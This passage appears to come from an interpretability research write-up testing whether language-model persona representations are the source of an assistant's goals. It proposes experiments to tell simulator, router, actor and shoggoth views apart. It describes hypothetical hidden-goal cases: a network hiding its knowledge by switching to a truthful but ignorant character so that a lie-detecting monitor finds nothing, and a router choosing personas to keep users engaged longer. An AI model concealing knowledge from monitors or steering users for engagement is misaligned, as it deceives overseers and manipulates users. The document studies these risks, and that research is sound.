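The researchers also set heads in Qwen to zero while a system prompt asked for the trait, starting with the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and then adding those in layers 15 and 19. The trait faded quickly, while general knowledge and coherence held up. Removing random heads did not make the trait fade in this way. This is stronger evidence than steering alone.

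The location of the high-scoring heads doesn't show that the persona originates there. Like direct logit attribution, the score doesn't account for where a head got its signal. The system prompt had already named the trait, so these heads may only have been carrying that instruction to the response. Persona vectors also existed in earlier layers, although they pointed in other directions. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, the high-scoring heads were spread over several layers.

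### Why the evidence fits more than one view

We infer from Marks and colleagues' definitions that persona representations would be active under all four views. A simulator has to represent the character it is simulating, and a router has to activate the character it selects. An actor or a shoggoth has to represent the part to play it convincingly. If later layers read that representation, steering it will change what the assistant does, regardless of what activated it. A persona feature could therefore be the source of the assistant's goals or pass on goals that arise elsewhere.

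Marks and colleagues give an example of deception in which no simulated character lies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be true, so a monitor that looks for a lying character might find nothing, even though the system as a whole is hiding what it knows.

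Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be skewed. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones, and the persona selection model will look better supported than it is. In one earlier study, new features made up less than 1% of the total. They often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

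Behaviour outside the Assistant's own replies is just as hard to interpret. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished user message that assigned a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained version typically gave both outcomes about equal probability across 50 variants. This could mean that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, as the operating system view holds.

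A different observation counts against a strong shoggoth view. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a code file and continued the file, showing no sign of goals that persist outside conversations. Overall, Marks and colleagues say these observations give little evidence either way, and they are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

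### What could tell the views apart?

The experiments below are inferences from the views and from the methods for tracing signals. The published studies contain pieces of them at most.

It would help to know what produces the persona signal. Lu and colleagues made a start by predicting each response's position on the assistant axis from the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. This shows that the message matters, but not what the network does with it. A simulator might infer which character suits the message, while a router might estimate which character will achieve the router's aim. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to trace the signal back to these intermediate estimates and change them one at a time.

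**Hold the persona signal fixed and change what is at stake.** Let $P$ be the persona activations, with ordinary value $p$, and let $G$ be a fact that matters to a suspected goal. The quantity to measure is

$$Y(\mathrm{do}(G = g', P = p)) - Y(\mathrm{do}(G = g, P = p))$$

where $Y$ is some measure of the assistant's conduct. An effect here does not by itself point to a goal outside the character, because a person with fixed traits also acts differently when the facts change. The fact has to be one that the Assistant would have no reason to care about, such as whether an equally helpful answer keeps the user online for longer. Holding $P$ fixed is also difficult. Fixing one direction leaves others free, as the half of the misbehaviour that survived in Drake and Eberstadt's models may illustrate.

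**One check is whether a single selection rule serves an aim that no character has.** Marks and colleagues' main example of a router is a model that developers train to keep users engaged. Suppose it can present a coach, who wants people to finish their work and leave, or a comedian, who only wants laughs. The table gives the network's internal estimate of how many minutes each user would stay.

| User | With the coach | With the comedian | Character presented |
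|---|---|---|---|
| Student before an exam | 30 | 5 | Coach |
| Bored commuter | 5 | 20 | Comedian |

Neither the coach nor the comedian wants to prolong the conversation, but the choice between them always does. Within each conversation, the features for the chosen persona would be active, and steering them would change the assistant's behavior. These two cases don't prove there is a router, because a coach suits a student and a comedian suits a bored commuter anyway. A researcher could raise only the estimate for the comedian to 40 in the student's conversation. If the comedian then appeared, the network would be choosing characters for engagement. The same rule would also have to predict the choice among other characters for other users.

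Detecting an actor would require a different test, because its goals belong to a second character. Researchers could look for traits that are active alongside the Assistant's and check whether changing them alters the Assistant's conduct while the Assistant's persona signal stays fixed. A shoggoth is the hardest to rule out, because its goals might use unfamiliar features that current tools tend to miss.

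*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)* proposes a related experiment on the narrower question of whether harmful fine-tuning shifts the Assistant towards bad characters or damages the network's ability to keep its characters distinct. The experiment would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how its personas answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the personas stayed distinct, the shift towards bad characters would not require damage to that ability.

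Before applying any of these tests to a commercial assistant, researchers could try them on two small models, one trained with a deliberately built router and one without. A test that can't distinguish the two would reveal little about a system whose design nobody knows.
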